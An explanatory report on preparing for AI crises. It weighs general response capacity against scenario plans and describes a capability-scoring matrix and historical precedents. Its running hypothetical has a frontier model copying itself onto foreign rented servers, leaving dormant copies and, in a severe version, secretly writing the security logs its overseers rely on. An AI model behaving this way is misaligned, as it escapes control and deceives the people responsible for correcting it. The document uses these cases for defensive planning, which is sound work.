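# Preparing for AI crises: general response capacity versus plans for particular scenarios

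## Two ways to prepare for an AI crisis

Governments, AI companies and philanthropic funders have started to prepare for crises that very advanced AI could cause, such as a model that its makers cannot switch off or a disease that someone designed with a model's help. Some of these preparations would help in almost any emergency, such as hiring staff who understand the technology, passing a law that lets officials act, and keeping a phone line staffed at night. Others are written plans for one particular emergency. Nobody has the money or time to do everything, and the people who work on the problem disagree about how much of each kind of preparation to do.

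### A model on rented computers

Suppose an AI company has trained a frontier model (one at the leading edge of what such systems can do) but has not released it. A cloud provider in another country then finds the model running on machines it rents out, under an account that nobody at the company recognises. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same case, in which the model copies itself out of the company, and argues that a government can learn from the case without knowing how likely it is. The government can ask who would detect the copy today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers would let the government stop the model.

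In the first day responders would need at least the following:

- A report. The provider has to notice something odd about one customer among thousands, and to know whom to tell.
- Confirmation that this is the missing model. Only the company can compare the copy with the original, so somebody there must pick up the phone and be willing to admit the loss.
- One agency in charge. The police, the cyber-security agency and the AI security institute would each have a claim. (An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as AISI in Britain or its American counterpart CAISI, which appears as CAISSI in documents of October 2026.)
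- A working guess about how the model got out.
- Power over machines in another country, which in practice means a foreign official who will sign an order or a provider who will act on a request.
- A way to stop the model that does not simply drive it somewhere else.
- Something true to tell allies and the public.

Responders may not know on the first morning how the model got out, but their guess affects whose rules apply. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, guidance that three American agencies published on 16 October 2026 defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An agent that acts on an attacker's instructions falls outside the definition. So the case looks like an ordinary security breach if a thief copied the model, and like the newer control incident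 if the model copied itself.

Switching off the machines is also only part of the job. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from threat neutralisation, which removes the threat before responders relax. A hostile system might have left dormant copies on other devices and could restart from them. The paper uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A hundred copies in twenty countries might meet that definition, while one copy on machines that a provider can unplug would not, and responders have to act before they know which they face.

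They would have to improvise much of this. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and developers had no common framework for detecting loss of control and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The American guidance of October 2026 partly fills this gap by recommending severity scoring, drills and channels for outside reports. But it is voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, so a foreign cloud provider may never read it.

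### From general capacity to scenario plans

Most of the list above is not specific to this model. An official with authority to decide, an expert who can read the evidence and a company that trusts the government enough to call it would help just as much in an AI-assisted cyberattack. They are part of general response capacity, or generic capacity, which consists of the people, powers, channels and relationships that help in many different crises.

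A scenario plan, or contingency plan, is a written set of actions, actors and triggers for one particular crisis. For the model on rented computers, it might name the official who phones the provider, require technicians to save evidence before they cut the power, and specify when the government would ask for a whole data centre to be shut down. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is closer to a scenario plan, and Gruetzemacher singles it out as thorough and comparatively specific. China's emergency system is closer to general response capacity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a single framework, in place since the early 2000s, that assigns responsibilities and makes preparation compulsory. It also describes a law that divides emergency response into the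 same four phases for every kind of emergency.

General response capacity and plans for particular scenarios are the ends of a scale, and many of the measures a planner would choose fall between them. A legal power to order the shutdown of any AI model, for example, would help against an escaped model or a chatbot that coaches people in making poison. It would not help against a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, or a small group that seizes power with AI systems that work exactly as intended. Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers are narrower. They are automatic cut-offs, like trading halts on a stock exchange, for accidents in which many AI systems interact faster than people can follow and breaking the connection ends the trouble. Some AI companies have also adopted "if-then commitments" to take stated safety measures whenever a model reaches a stated level of dangerous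 ability.

| Preparation | What it settles in advance | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff and a duty officer | Who answers, and almost nothing about the crisis | Nearly any AI emergency, and many others |
| Power to order any model shut down | The action, and who may order it | Crises that end when a known model stops |
| Circuit-breaker | The trigger and an automatic action | Accidents among connected systems |
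| If-then commitment | A threshold of ability and the measures that follow | Dangers for which somebody wrote a threshold |
| Playbook for an escaped model | Actors, actions, triggers and their order | A model outside its maker's control |

Other professions also range from planning for specific scenarios to relying on a general capacity to respond. Baiocchi and Fox (2013), in *Surprise!*, compared 13 professions for RAND. Athletes and stage performers, who work in the most controlled settings, can plan a reaction to nearly any contingency. Operating theatre staff rely partly on checklists and partly on basic frameworks for responding. People working behind enemy lines find it almost impossible to plan for specific surprises, so they use a general-purpose routine. The evidence comes from discussions with practitioners, so it reflects what they believe works, and it doesn't show which of these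 settings an AI crisis would resemble.

Where a preparation stands on the scale depends on its carry-over, the share of its value that remains when a different crisis arrives from the one it was for. A no-regret investment has very high carry-over, and it helps in nearly every future and does harm in none. One way to look for such investments is capability-based planning, in which planners list things a government can do to a target, such as "contain a deployed model", and check each of these capabilities against many scenarios instead of planning only for the most likely one. They can also set aside some scenarios while choosing, and use these held-out scenarios afterwards to test their choices.

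### Transformative AI and deep uncertainty

The crises that worry planners most would come around the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Convergence Analysis, a research group, compared definitions of the term and found that they differ in wording but agree in judging AI by its effects. The definitions don't specify how the system works or whether it matches people at every task, so a narrow system that made energy abundant would qualify. The group also warns that such AI would transform society some time after it is developed, although the gap may be short.

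The crunch period is the months or few years just before transformative AI arrives, when decisions are urgent. Mengesha and colleagues note that expert forecasts of AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude, so a planner can't rule out that the crunch period has already begun or that it is decades away.

AI crises involve deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. Insurers can price house fires because they have a long record of past fires, and official methods tend to assume that a similar record exists. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those it puts below a 1-in-100,000-year likelihood. Mengesha and colleagues object that a new kind of AI crisis would fall outside these limits, and that some forecasts now put extreme AI risks well above the likelihood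 floor.

### Ordinary and deep surprise

An ordinary surprise is a crisis that was on the planner's list but whose timing or size was unexpected. A deep surprise is a crisis that was on nobody's list, or one that breaks an assumption shared by every scenario on the list.

The distinction follows one that Zvi Lanir, an Israeli writer on intelligence, drew in 1983 when he examined the Yom Kippur War, in which Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) recounts that Lanir called the war a fundamental surprise because, beyond the unexpected time and place of the attack, it showed that Israel's picture of its own military and social strength was false. A situational surprise, by contrast, is an unexpected move by an adversary that still fits the victim's idea of how the world works.

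*Fundamental On Situational Surprise* (Wears and Webb, 2011) takes from Lanir four differences between situational and fundamental surprise, and all four appear in two versions of the rented-computers case. In the mild version, a government has "escaped model" on its list and expects one to escape from a domestic company in a few years. Instead, one escapes abroad this spring. Officials look foolish, but nothing they believed about AI was false. They knew what to watch for, and a tip-off a week earlier would have let them stop it. The lesson, to watch more providers and start sooner, is easy to absorb.

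In the severe version, the model has for months been writing the security logs that the company and the government both relied on. Every scenario on the list depended on trust in those logs, so officials could not have put this danger on a watch list without already doubting them. An early tip-off would itself have been the shock, which is the strangest of Lanir's marks. Learning from the event is also hard, because it means giving up a picture of how the whole system works. Wears and Webb found a strong tendency to retell such events in local, technical terms, and officials would be tempted to treat this one as another escaped model.

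Specialists sometimes disagree about how to classify a surprise. *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (Bar, 2025), by a former Israeli intelligence officer, classes the 1973 war as situational because the two attacking armies were the main focus of Israeli intelligence at the time. Bar's test is whether anyone had thought the threat possible, while Lanir's is whether the event wrecked the victim's view of itself. Deep surprise covers both kinds of failure, so it includes the 1973 war, a known threat that a shared preconception ruled out.

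Bar also argues that recovery is slower after a fundamental surprise than after a surprise from a known threat. When the threat is known, most of the means to collect and analyse information already exist and can be turned on the enemy quickly. Otherwise they have to be built, and extra money shortens the delay only slightly. American signals intelligence had a single Japanese linguist until 1937 and only a handful before Pearl Harbor, and intercepted messages were of no use without people who could read them. This supports building expertise before a crisis, but counts against making that expertise wholly general, since Japanese linguists would have been little help against another enemy.

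The large American medical centre that Wears and Webb studied met both kinds of surprise in one week. A hardware failure took down nearly all its computer systems for 67 hours. Staff could make sense of the outage, as a total failure had happened 13 years before. But the system would not restart, because an abandoned project had changed the permissions on its start-up files and nobody in the IT department knew. The full explanation took about 36 hours to emerge, and the hospital had to cope in the meantime. Hurricanes are frequent in the region, so it had a well-rehearsed incident command system, which it used to manage the computer failure. Staff tracked patients with the armbands and reserved numbers meant for mass-casualty events. A quick registration method that the emergency department was about to introduce worked less well, and some patients got "lost" in the system. As far as anyone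 knows, no patient was harmed.

The hospital's hurricane plan included a good deal of general capacity. Its rehearsed command system carried over to the computer failure, but the untried registration method did not. This is one hospital, and unlike broken computers, an escaped model might adapt to what responders do.

### Who prepares, and with what

A cabinet office, the central office that coordinates ministries, can ask for new laws and bring decision-makers together. RAND designs some of its exercises for about this level. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which players acted as a committee of America's National Security Council and recommended a response. An AI security institute has technical staff but usually cannot give orders. A company is the first to see what its own model does and can act within minutes, but it has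 commercial reasons to keep quiet. A funder has no powers but can pay for work that nobody else has a reason to do.

AI companies are already making their own plans. In October, Curi (2026) reported on the industry's worst-case preparations in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* described Anthropic, OpenAI and others as running scenarios of a runaway AI. A public revolt and a runaway model are quite different crises, and a company that prepares for one may be no better prepared for the other.

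All these planners have limited money and limited attention from the few people who can make decisions. Mengesha and colleagues expect any broad set of scenarios to produce a list of capabilities well beyond what a government could afford, and their own small team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 it identified. Time is the harder limit. Preparations differ in lead time (how long they take to build) and shelf life (how long they stay useful without upkeep). A new law may take years to pass and then serve for decades, while a plan full of phone numbers and model names takes weeks to write and could be out of date within a year. Once the crunch period starts, it is probably too late to begin anything with a long lead time.

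### The case for each

People who would spend most of the budget on general capacity can point to past failures of prediction. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners did not anticipate that COVID-19 would spread through people without symptoms. They knew far more about influenza than anyone knows about transformative AI. Mengesha and colleagues note that even the most likely scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted, or at all. A budget split among five detailed plans may therefore produce none that fits the actual crisis. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also concludes that uncertainty about AI scenarios calls for a nimble approach, with better-informed policymakers and a fast response. Nobody can monitor or anticipate a deep surprise, so the only options are to respond and learn, and both depend on having people, powers and relationships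 in place beforehand.

The first argument for scenario plans is that bringing institutions together does not by itself stop a model. In a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, with tentative results, mobilising institutions helped across most scenarios. But when they counted only measures that would change the outcome, mobilising institutions scored almost nothing, and containing deployed models ranked highest. Containment needs specific preparation. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen too fast for human decision-making, and that the harshest measures, such as shutting down networks or power, need an agreed system of authorisation. Leaders are also more likely to approve a shutdown if they already know the harm will be manageable, so someone has to work out beforehand which hospitals would lose electricity. Plans are still needed when the threat is uncertain. In *AI Emergency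 Preparedness*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) draw on counter-terrorism and pandemic preparedness, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing, and recommend response plans for both plausible threats and worst cases.

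## Working out what a response would need

The list of needs for the model on rented computers came from one scenario. A designed disease or an AI-assisted attack on the power grid would produce a different list, and a planner needs a single list of what a government must be able to do in all of them. The planner also has to rank the items, because paying for all of them will always cost more than the budget allows. Planners in defence and disaster relief have worked on this problem for more than twenty years, and in August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues tried those planners' methods on AI crises.

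### Ranking risks or testing capabilities

Most governments start by assessing risks. In Britain, the department in charge of each risk estimates how likely it is within the next two to five years and how much harm it would do, and writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible. Panels of outside experts then review the work, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The estimates can be rough even for a hazard that scientists understand. Britain's National Audit Office reports that in 2025 the government put the chance of severe space weather within five years at 5–25%.

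A ranking that multiplies likelihood by impact can be no more reliable than its likelihood estimates. Suppose a playbook for an escaped model would prevent 90 units of harm if a model escaped and none in any other crisis, while a trained duty office would prevent 30 units in every crisis. If p is the probability that the next crisis is an escaped model, the playbook prevents 90p units on average and the office prevents 30, so the playbook is the better choice when p is above one third. A planner who puts p at 10% would choose the office and one who puts it at 50% would choose the playbook, and under deep uncertainty neither can show that the other is wrong.

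Capability-based planning avoids a choice between general capacity and plans for particular scenarios. Paul Davis urged planners to stop designing forces around one threat and one scenario in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a 2002 RAND study for the Pentagon. According to the National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), the older method's reliance on single scenarios was a bigger problem than its focus on threats. So scenarios are still useful, as long as planners consider many of them.

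Davis starts with a list of scenario names, ranging from a North Korean invasion to an American attack on Latin American drug lords. He thinks the list does little except broaden the imagination. Planners then choose a few hard missions that matter in many scenarios and need the attention of top leaders. They leave out missions such as air superiority, which the air force will look after anyway. Next they break each mission into the components whose failure could make it fail. To halt an invasion quickly, commanders must bring in troops and supplies, set up command and communications, get past the air defences and attack the advancing army. Finally, planners set a measure. An invader who meets little resistance covers 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so stopping one within 100 kilometres means having the components ready on roughly the first day.

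Davis wanted planners to state missions as results, such as halting an army, and to treat aircraft and bandwidth as inputs. He also left the means open, so either stealth aircraft or long-range missiles could satisfy "suppress or avoid air defences". Someone planning for AI crises who followed him would write "stop a model running on foreign machines within two days" and leave open whether to do it through a treaty, a contract with cloud providers or a technical cut-off.

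Robust Decision Making, which RAND researchers developed from the early 1990s, is a method for choosing among strategies without first agreeing on a forecast. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, asked which actions today would serve our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. As Lempert and Popper describe the method, people propose a strategy that they hope will hold up in many futures, and software runs it through a large number of simulated futures to find those in which it fails. People then revise the strategy and try again. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend the method for cases where a best estimate of the future cannot be made. Strategies can also include built-in adjustments. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example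 of a safety valve in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cuts from becoming too expensive.

Robust Decision Making normally needs a simulation to estimate how a strategy would perform. Engineers have such models for river floods, but nobody has a trustworthy one for an AI system that escapes its developers. Mengesha and colleagues use human judgement instead of a simulation.

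### A matrix of scenarios and capabilities

The method produces a matrix with scenarios along one side and government capabilities along the other. In each cell, a rater judges how much that capability would help in that scenario.

The scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattack. The team preferred crises with a clear trigger or tangible harm, because these mark when the crisis begins. Within each class it wanted scenarios that differ as much as possible, whatever their likelihood. So it chose three yes/no questions for each class in advance and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers.

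| Class | The three questions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few hold the dangerous AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have the authority to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have the authority? Do only a few hold the dangerous AI? |
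| AI and cyberattack | Does someone intend the outcome? Do only a few hold the dangerous AI? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes/no questions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, which would make 32 scenarios in all. The library is slightly smaller, and the team gives its size as 28 in one part of the paper and 29 in another. Where several scenarios fitted a combination, the team kept the most severe. The grid makes planners write down cases they would probably skip in a brainstorm, such as an unintended concentration of power in which authorised people approved every step. But it only covers factors that somebody thought to ask about. None of the six questions concerns speed or the country in which the AI runs, and the country caused much of the difficulty in the rented-computers case. Mengesha and colleagues accept that another team would draw a different grid.

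The team writes each capability as a function and a target, so containing a deployed model is "contain × deployment". The functions follow the phases of incident response, and there are eleven kinds of target. The team considered 65 capabilities critical. It lists what a government would need but does not assess how much of it any particular government has.

A rater then makes five judgements for each cell, three of them yes/no gates and two of them scales from 1 to 3:

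- **Applicable (A).** The scenario creates a need for the capability. If it does not, the rater leaves the rest of the cell blank.
- **Deployable (D).** A competent government could improvise the capability in the time available. A "no" here means that someone has to build it beforehand.
- **Necessary (N).** No realistic substitute exists, so the response fails without it.
- **Effectiveness (E).** 1 is no better than doing nothing, 2 is partial, and 3 changes the course of the crisis on a main objective.
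- **Externalities (X).** 1 means that using the capability costs only money and effort. 2 is significant harm. 3 is severe, with damage that lasts for years afterwards or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

Each scenario also has a severity score (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to humanity's survival. Raters write down their reasons before scoring. They score effectiveness and externalities separately because some measures are both very effective and very damaging, and a combined score would hide that.

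### One capability, one scenario

As an example, "contain × compute", the ability to cut an AI system off from the machines it runs on, can be rated for the model on rented computers. The ratings that follow are illustrative, not the team's own. Suppose the model copies itself out at hour 0 and the foreign provider reports it at hour 20. At hour 48 there is still only one copy, but by day 5 there are copies with providers in four more countries. Suppose also that the copies would eventually threaten humanity's survival if nobody stopped them, so S = 3.

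Raters first decide when the government would act. They move along the timeline until three conditions hold: the scenario has created a need, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action can reach its target. At hour 0 the need exists but nobody knows about it. All three conditions hold at hour 20, so raters judge A, E, N and X as of then.

A is 1, since there is clearly something to contain. E is 3, because shutting down the only copy ends the escape. The E score depends on the convention that raters assume the capabilities that would enable this one are missing and the ones that come after it are in place. In this case, that means the government has no detection system of its own and has to wait for the provider's report, but someone competent will search for dormant copies afterwards.

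N is 1 if the company cannot reach the machines and the provider will not act without an order. If the provider would have shut the machines down anyway, a substitute exists and N is 0. The rating therefore depends on a guess about how one foreign firm would behave. X is 2 because other customers on the same machines lose service.

To score D, the rater finds the last moment before waiting makes matters worse, which here is hour 48. A government that has no agreement with the provider's country could hardly negotiate one in two days, so D is 0 and somebody has to arrange the power in advance. If the provider had reported the model only on day 5, E would have dropped to 2 as well, because the order would have reached only one of several copies.

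### Choosing a rule

The ratings alone don't rank the capabilities. A government also has to decide what it wants from its preparations, and Mengesha and colleagues translate each possible aim into a rule that sets a condition on the ratings. A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in the library that meet the condition.

| Rule | Condition | Aim | Illustrative cell |
|---|---|---|---|
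| No-regret | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Help without severe side effects | Meets it |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Change the outcome | Meets it |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Help that costs only money and effort | Fails, since X = 2 |
| Load-bearing | N = 1, E ≥ 2 | Leave no gap that nothing else can fill | Meets it |
| Worst-case | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | Insure against the most severe scenarios | Meets it |

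Despite its name, the no-regret rule allows significant harm to third parties. The paper has two versions of the worst-case rule. The strict one counts only existential scenarios, and the other also counts global catastrophes (S ≥ 2). Only seven scenarios in the library are existential, so no capability can score above 7/28, or 0.25, under the strict version, and a low score there means less than the same score under another rule. The rules identify which capabilities are worth having, but none of their conditions include D, which shows whether a government can wait until the crisis to develop them.

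The rules deliberately leave out probabilities. A planner who trusts a forecast can add weights to the scenarios, but this brings back the disagreement that the method was meant to avoid.

### What the pilot found

Four of the five authors did the rating. They covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells, so a single rater making five judgements per cell would make about 9,000. The team also tried language models as raters, but says someone would first have to check them against human experts. It describes its results as underpowered and treats the ranking as tentative.

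Institutional mobilisation and joint action with other countries, both coordination capabilities, ranked highest under most rules. Under the decisive-only rule, institutional mobilisation fell to 0.04 (one of the 28 scenarios in the library), while "contain × deployment" rose to 0.32 (nine scenarios) and ranked first.

The scoring method probably doesn't explain the gap. Raters assumed that the measures mobilisation leads to, such as containment, were already available, which should have raised mobilisation's score. Mobilisation apparently makes other measures possible but seldom ends a crisis. Containment decided the outcome in fewer than a third of the scenarios, so a government that prepared only for containment would still lack a decisive response to most scenarios in the library.

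Because the other rules largely agree on the ranking, Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government can start on the top items before its ministers agree on how much risk to accept. Some of that agreement is built in, though, because four of the five rules use the same threshold for effectiveness, E ≥ 2. The ranking broke down under the one rule that raised it. Ministers would still have to agree on whether to pay for measures that help or only for those that solve the problem.

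For each scenario, the team also counted the capabilities that were applicable, necessary and at least partly effective. Responding to loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 at once. If a response works only when all 12 capabilities work, and each independently works 90% of the time, the response works about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Making one of the 12 perfect raises that only to 31%, and leaving one out lowers it to zero. A government that buys the capabilities one at a time, in order of their scores, could therefore have almost no protection for years.

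This result depends heavily on which capabilities raters judge "necessary", and a rater who imagines a runaway AI may judge nearly all of them so. That could overstate what a response needs, since an incomplete response might still reduce the damage, and the authors say only that an incomplete set "may effectively" be worth nothing. The result could also understate the need, because 52 capabilities have no ratings and some of those may be necessary too. The figure of 12 is a maximum. Scenarios within one class differed from each other about as much as the classes did, so a planner cannot tell from the label "loss of control" how demanding a crisis will be.

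Few capabilities were indispensable for responding to the biological scenarios, and none were for "Winning the AGI Race", a scenario about the concentration of power. Either the list of capabilities is missing something, or emergency response is the wrong way to deal with that problem.

The pilot also gives a rough idea of what governments could improvise during a crisis. All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed advance preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattack. Public health and cyber-security agencies already exist, which probably explains much of the difference. The team found only one family of capabilities that was unique to existential scenarios, which was containing compute, models, deployments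 and infrastructure. That would mean preparing for the worst cases requires few capabilities beyond those needed for other crises, although the team had not yet rated the severity of its cyber scenarios.

### When the scenarios are lopsided

A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it is decisive, so the mix of scenarios in the library implicitly weights the score. For example, a capability that is decisive in six of eight loss-of-control scenarios and in none of the other twenty scores 6/28, or 0.21. In a library of 15 scenarios, 12 of them about loss of control, the same success rate would make it decisive in nine and raise its score to 0.60, even though neither the capability nor the world had changed.

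The United States based its preparations on a similar library of scenarios. After the attacks of September 2001, the President's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The council left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because it thought responders were already well prepared for them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed the tasks that each scenario would require and merged them into a single list of more than 1,600. It then picked about 300 critical tasks and grouped them into 36 capabilities, which became the Target Capabilities List.

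Mengesha and colleagues cite this as a case of bias that skewed the resulting list towards terrorism, but the evidence is more mixed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, reviewed the definitions of the 36 capabilities and found that 30 applied to every kind of emergency (*DHS' Efforts to Enhance First Responders' All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve*, 2005). DHS estimated that about 80% of the tasks would come up whatever the scenario. One expert told the auditors that managing the Pentagon site on 11 September had combined five familiar routines: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

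The scenarios' bias toward terrorism did show in prevention, where all five capabilities were specific to terrorism. The protection of critical infrastructure was too. The scenarios thus produced a fairly general list of capabilities for the response and a narrow one for everything before it. However, the auditors worked from written definitions and did not examine whether the scenarios were appropriate. A capability such as "medical surge" can be defined to cover every hazard, yet planners may still size it for the wrong one.

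Funding favoured terrorism more heavily than the list did. In the 2005 financial year, almost three of every four grant dollars for first responders went to three programmes aimed at terrorism, about $2.4 billion against $960 million for all-hazards programmes. This was mostly because Congress had tied the largest grants to terrorism by law. State and local officials complained that the emphasis was too heavy and asked for equipment they could also use in ordinary disasters. The president had ordered an all-hazards approach in 2003, but Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reported that DHS agreed to shift its focus only in 2005, after those complaints. DHS officials told the auditors that the earlier rules had already allowed equipment that served both purposes.

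The American overlap was so large because a bombed building and a collapsed one need much the same rescuers. AI crises may overlap less. Coordination would carry over between them, as firefighting did, but cutting off a model has little in common with containing a disease. A lopsided AI library would therefore probably most distort the containment part of the list, which led under the decisive-only rule.

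GAO also noted that the council had chosen its scenarios without regard to probability, and GAO could not see how DHS would then decide which gaps to close first. Mengesha and colleagues say their AI matrix likewise puts capabilities in order but does not allocate resources.

Lists of this kind also last a long time. DHS's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) had 37 entries. When the government replaced it with "core capabilities", the *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matched every old entry to a new one, though a few of the matches were unclear. Mengesha and colleagues think that scenarios from the mid-2000s went on influencing American capabilities long after the threats had changed, though the crosswalk doesn't prove that the old scenarios shaped the new list. They want any AI library to have fixed signposts for revising it.

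### Britain's National Capabilities Assessment

According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials cannot predict exactly how risks will unfold, so they prepare for the consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services. They keep stockpiles and expert teams for any emergency. The government checks whether such preparations are good enough through an internal National Capabilities Assessment. According to the Cabinet Office, officials measure readiness against the government's reasonable worst cases, and in 2026 they held sessions on all 23 of its response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated red team looked for faults in the assessment, with support from the Government Office for Science.

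The government says it is now acting on "systemic findings", but its report leaves them out, so outsiders cannot tell which of the 23 are weak. The test also takes its worst cases as given. It can show that Britain is unready for a listed scenario, but if the scenario omits the decisive feature of a real crisis, the test will not reveal the gap in preparation, as happened with the influenza plan before COVID-19.

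Neither half of this system fully covers AI. The Cabinet Office's report discusses it among longer-term challenges, in terms of jobs, cyberattacks and deepfakes, and Britain's risk register treats it as a chronic risk that builds up slowly. Mengesha and colleagues consider the National Capabilities Assessment the only current way for Britain to prepare for an acute AI crisis. The assessment would need a set of AI scenarios, and they found no body responsible for using those scenarios to work out what departments must be able to do together.

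## Testing which preparations carry over to unforeseen crises

Mengesha and colleagues rated capabilities against crises that people had already imagined, but planners also have to judge in advance whether a preparation would help in an unforeseen one. Part of the answer comes from sociologists who studied how towns coped with floods, explosions and fires. They noticed that officials ran into many of the same problems whatever the disaster.

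### Why anything carries over

The Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University studied more than 100 community disasters in the seven years up to 1972. Drawing on those studies, *A Perspective on Disaster Planning* (Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps, 1972) distinguishes two kinds of demands in a disaster. Hazard demands, which it calls "agent-generated", come from the event itself and include warning people, rescuing them, treating the injured and protecting everyone from follow-on dangers such as fire. Response demands come from the attempt to cope. Responders have to pass on information, keep reassessing the situation, get people and equipment to the right places, coordinate, and settle who has authority.

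Different crises make similar demands on responders partly because so many organisations turn up. *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (Quarantelli, 1994) cites a Canadian team that counted 346 organisations on site at a 1990 fire near Nanticoke. Those organisations form almost 60,000 pairs (346 × 345 ÷ 2), and only a few pairs would ever need to talk, but nobody knows beforehand which ones. The organisations also give up some control over their own work, and the line between public and private property blurs. An escaped model and a designed disease would both cause these problems, although the first requires finding every copy and the second requires making a vaccine.

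Quarantelli concluded that planning should be mainly generic, under one coordinating organisation, with special provisions for distinctive hazards, such as how to decontaminate an area after a radiation leak. In his view, a hazard's type matters less than its speed, warning time and duration, and whether anyone can control it. Most earthquakes and explosions give no warning, so they pose similar problems. Two chemical accidents can have little in common, since one substance may explode and another pollute. Some hazard demands also recur across hazards. The same kind of warning persuades people to leave whether the danger is a cyclone, a chemical spill or radioactive fallout, so planners can't treat all hazard demands as specific and all response demands as general.

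These findings may not transfer fully to AI. Dynes and colleagues left out riots and other conflicts, which they said differ from natural disasters in important ways. A crisis that involves a thief or a hostile model is closer to a conflict, since either could read the responders' messages. Quarantelli also excluded catastrophes, which he thought were as different from disasters as disasters are from everyday emergencies. And he advised responders to get reliable information before they act, but that delay is harmful if a model is copying itself to new machines in the meantime.

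Generic planning has critics even for natural disasters. In *The All Needs Approach to Emergency Response*, Donahue, Cunnion and colleagues (2012) contend that both "all hazards" planning and planning for specific scenarios have fallen short in practice because they didn't address what the affected communities thought they needed. So planners have to test whether a preparation carries over, even if it is labeled general. They can run five tests without waiting for a crisis, though each can mislead.

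### Breadth across scenarios

The simplest test is to count the scenarios in which a preparation would help, as the no-regret rule does in the matrix of scenarios and capabilities. The count is meaningful only if the planner rates the specific preparation, not its general category. For example, a planner who rates "communication" will count every scenario, even if the preparation is a list of forty phone numbers, which helps only when those forty people are the right ones to call.

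A library with more scenarios in some classes than in others distorts the count. The planner can reduce this distortion by calculating the share of scenarios in each class where a capability is decisive, then averaging the shares across the four classes. A capability that is decisive in three quarters of the loss-of-control scenarios and in no others averages 0.19, whether the library has eight loss-of-control scenarios or twelve. The planner is still choosing to give every class equal weight.

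A scenario library can also be narrow in ways that its classes don't show. Mengesha and colleagues compared their scenarios with five pictures of the world in 2030 published by the British government. They found that every scenario fits at least two of them, but the scenarios fit "Take-off" better than "Slow Burn". A preparation could therefore score well without being tested much against a crisis that builds slowly.

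The test also gives misleading results when every rater holds the same false belief, because the error affects the ratings in every scenario and makes a bad measure look broadly useful. Many officials believe that people panic in disasters. Raters who believed this would judge holding back warnings until the last minute, or sending large security forces, to be useful in almost any crisis. Dynes and colleagues found the belief almost entirely wrong. Before Hurricane Carla in 1961, the practical problem was getting people to move. More than half a million people left the coasts of Texas and Louisiana, in what was then by far the largest evacuation in recent American history, yet about 35% of residents stayed in their own homes and another 22% stayed elsewhere in their communities.

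### Scenarios kept back

A planner can simulate an unforeseen crisis by scoring the chosen package on held-out scenarios, which played no part in the choice. Suppose the package helps in 16 of the 20 scenarios used to choose it (80%) and in 3 of the 8 held-out ones (about 38%). Dividing the second share by the first gives about 0.47, a rough estimate of how well the package carries over. Anyone with a completed matrix already has the ratings, so this takes little extra work.

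The result depends on which scenarios the planner hides. A random sample will resemble the remaining scenarios, making the test too easy. Hiding a whole class, such as every cyberattack, makes the test harder, but scenarios in the pilot varied as much within a class as between classes. It is probably better to hide all scenarios that share a feature. The planner could hide every scenario in which the AI acts without human approval, or use Quarantelli's list and hide every crisis that arrives without warning.

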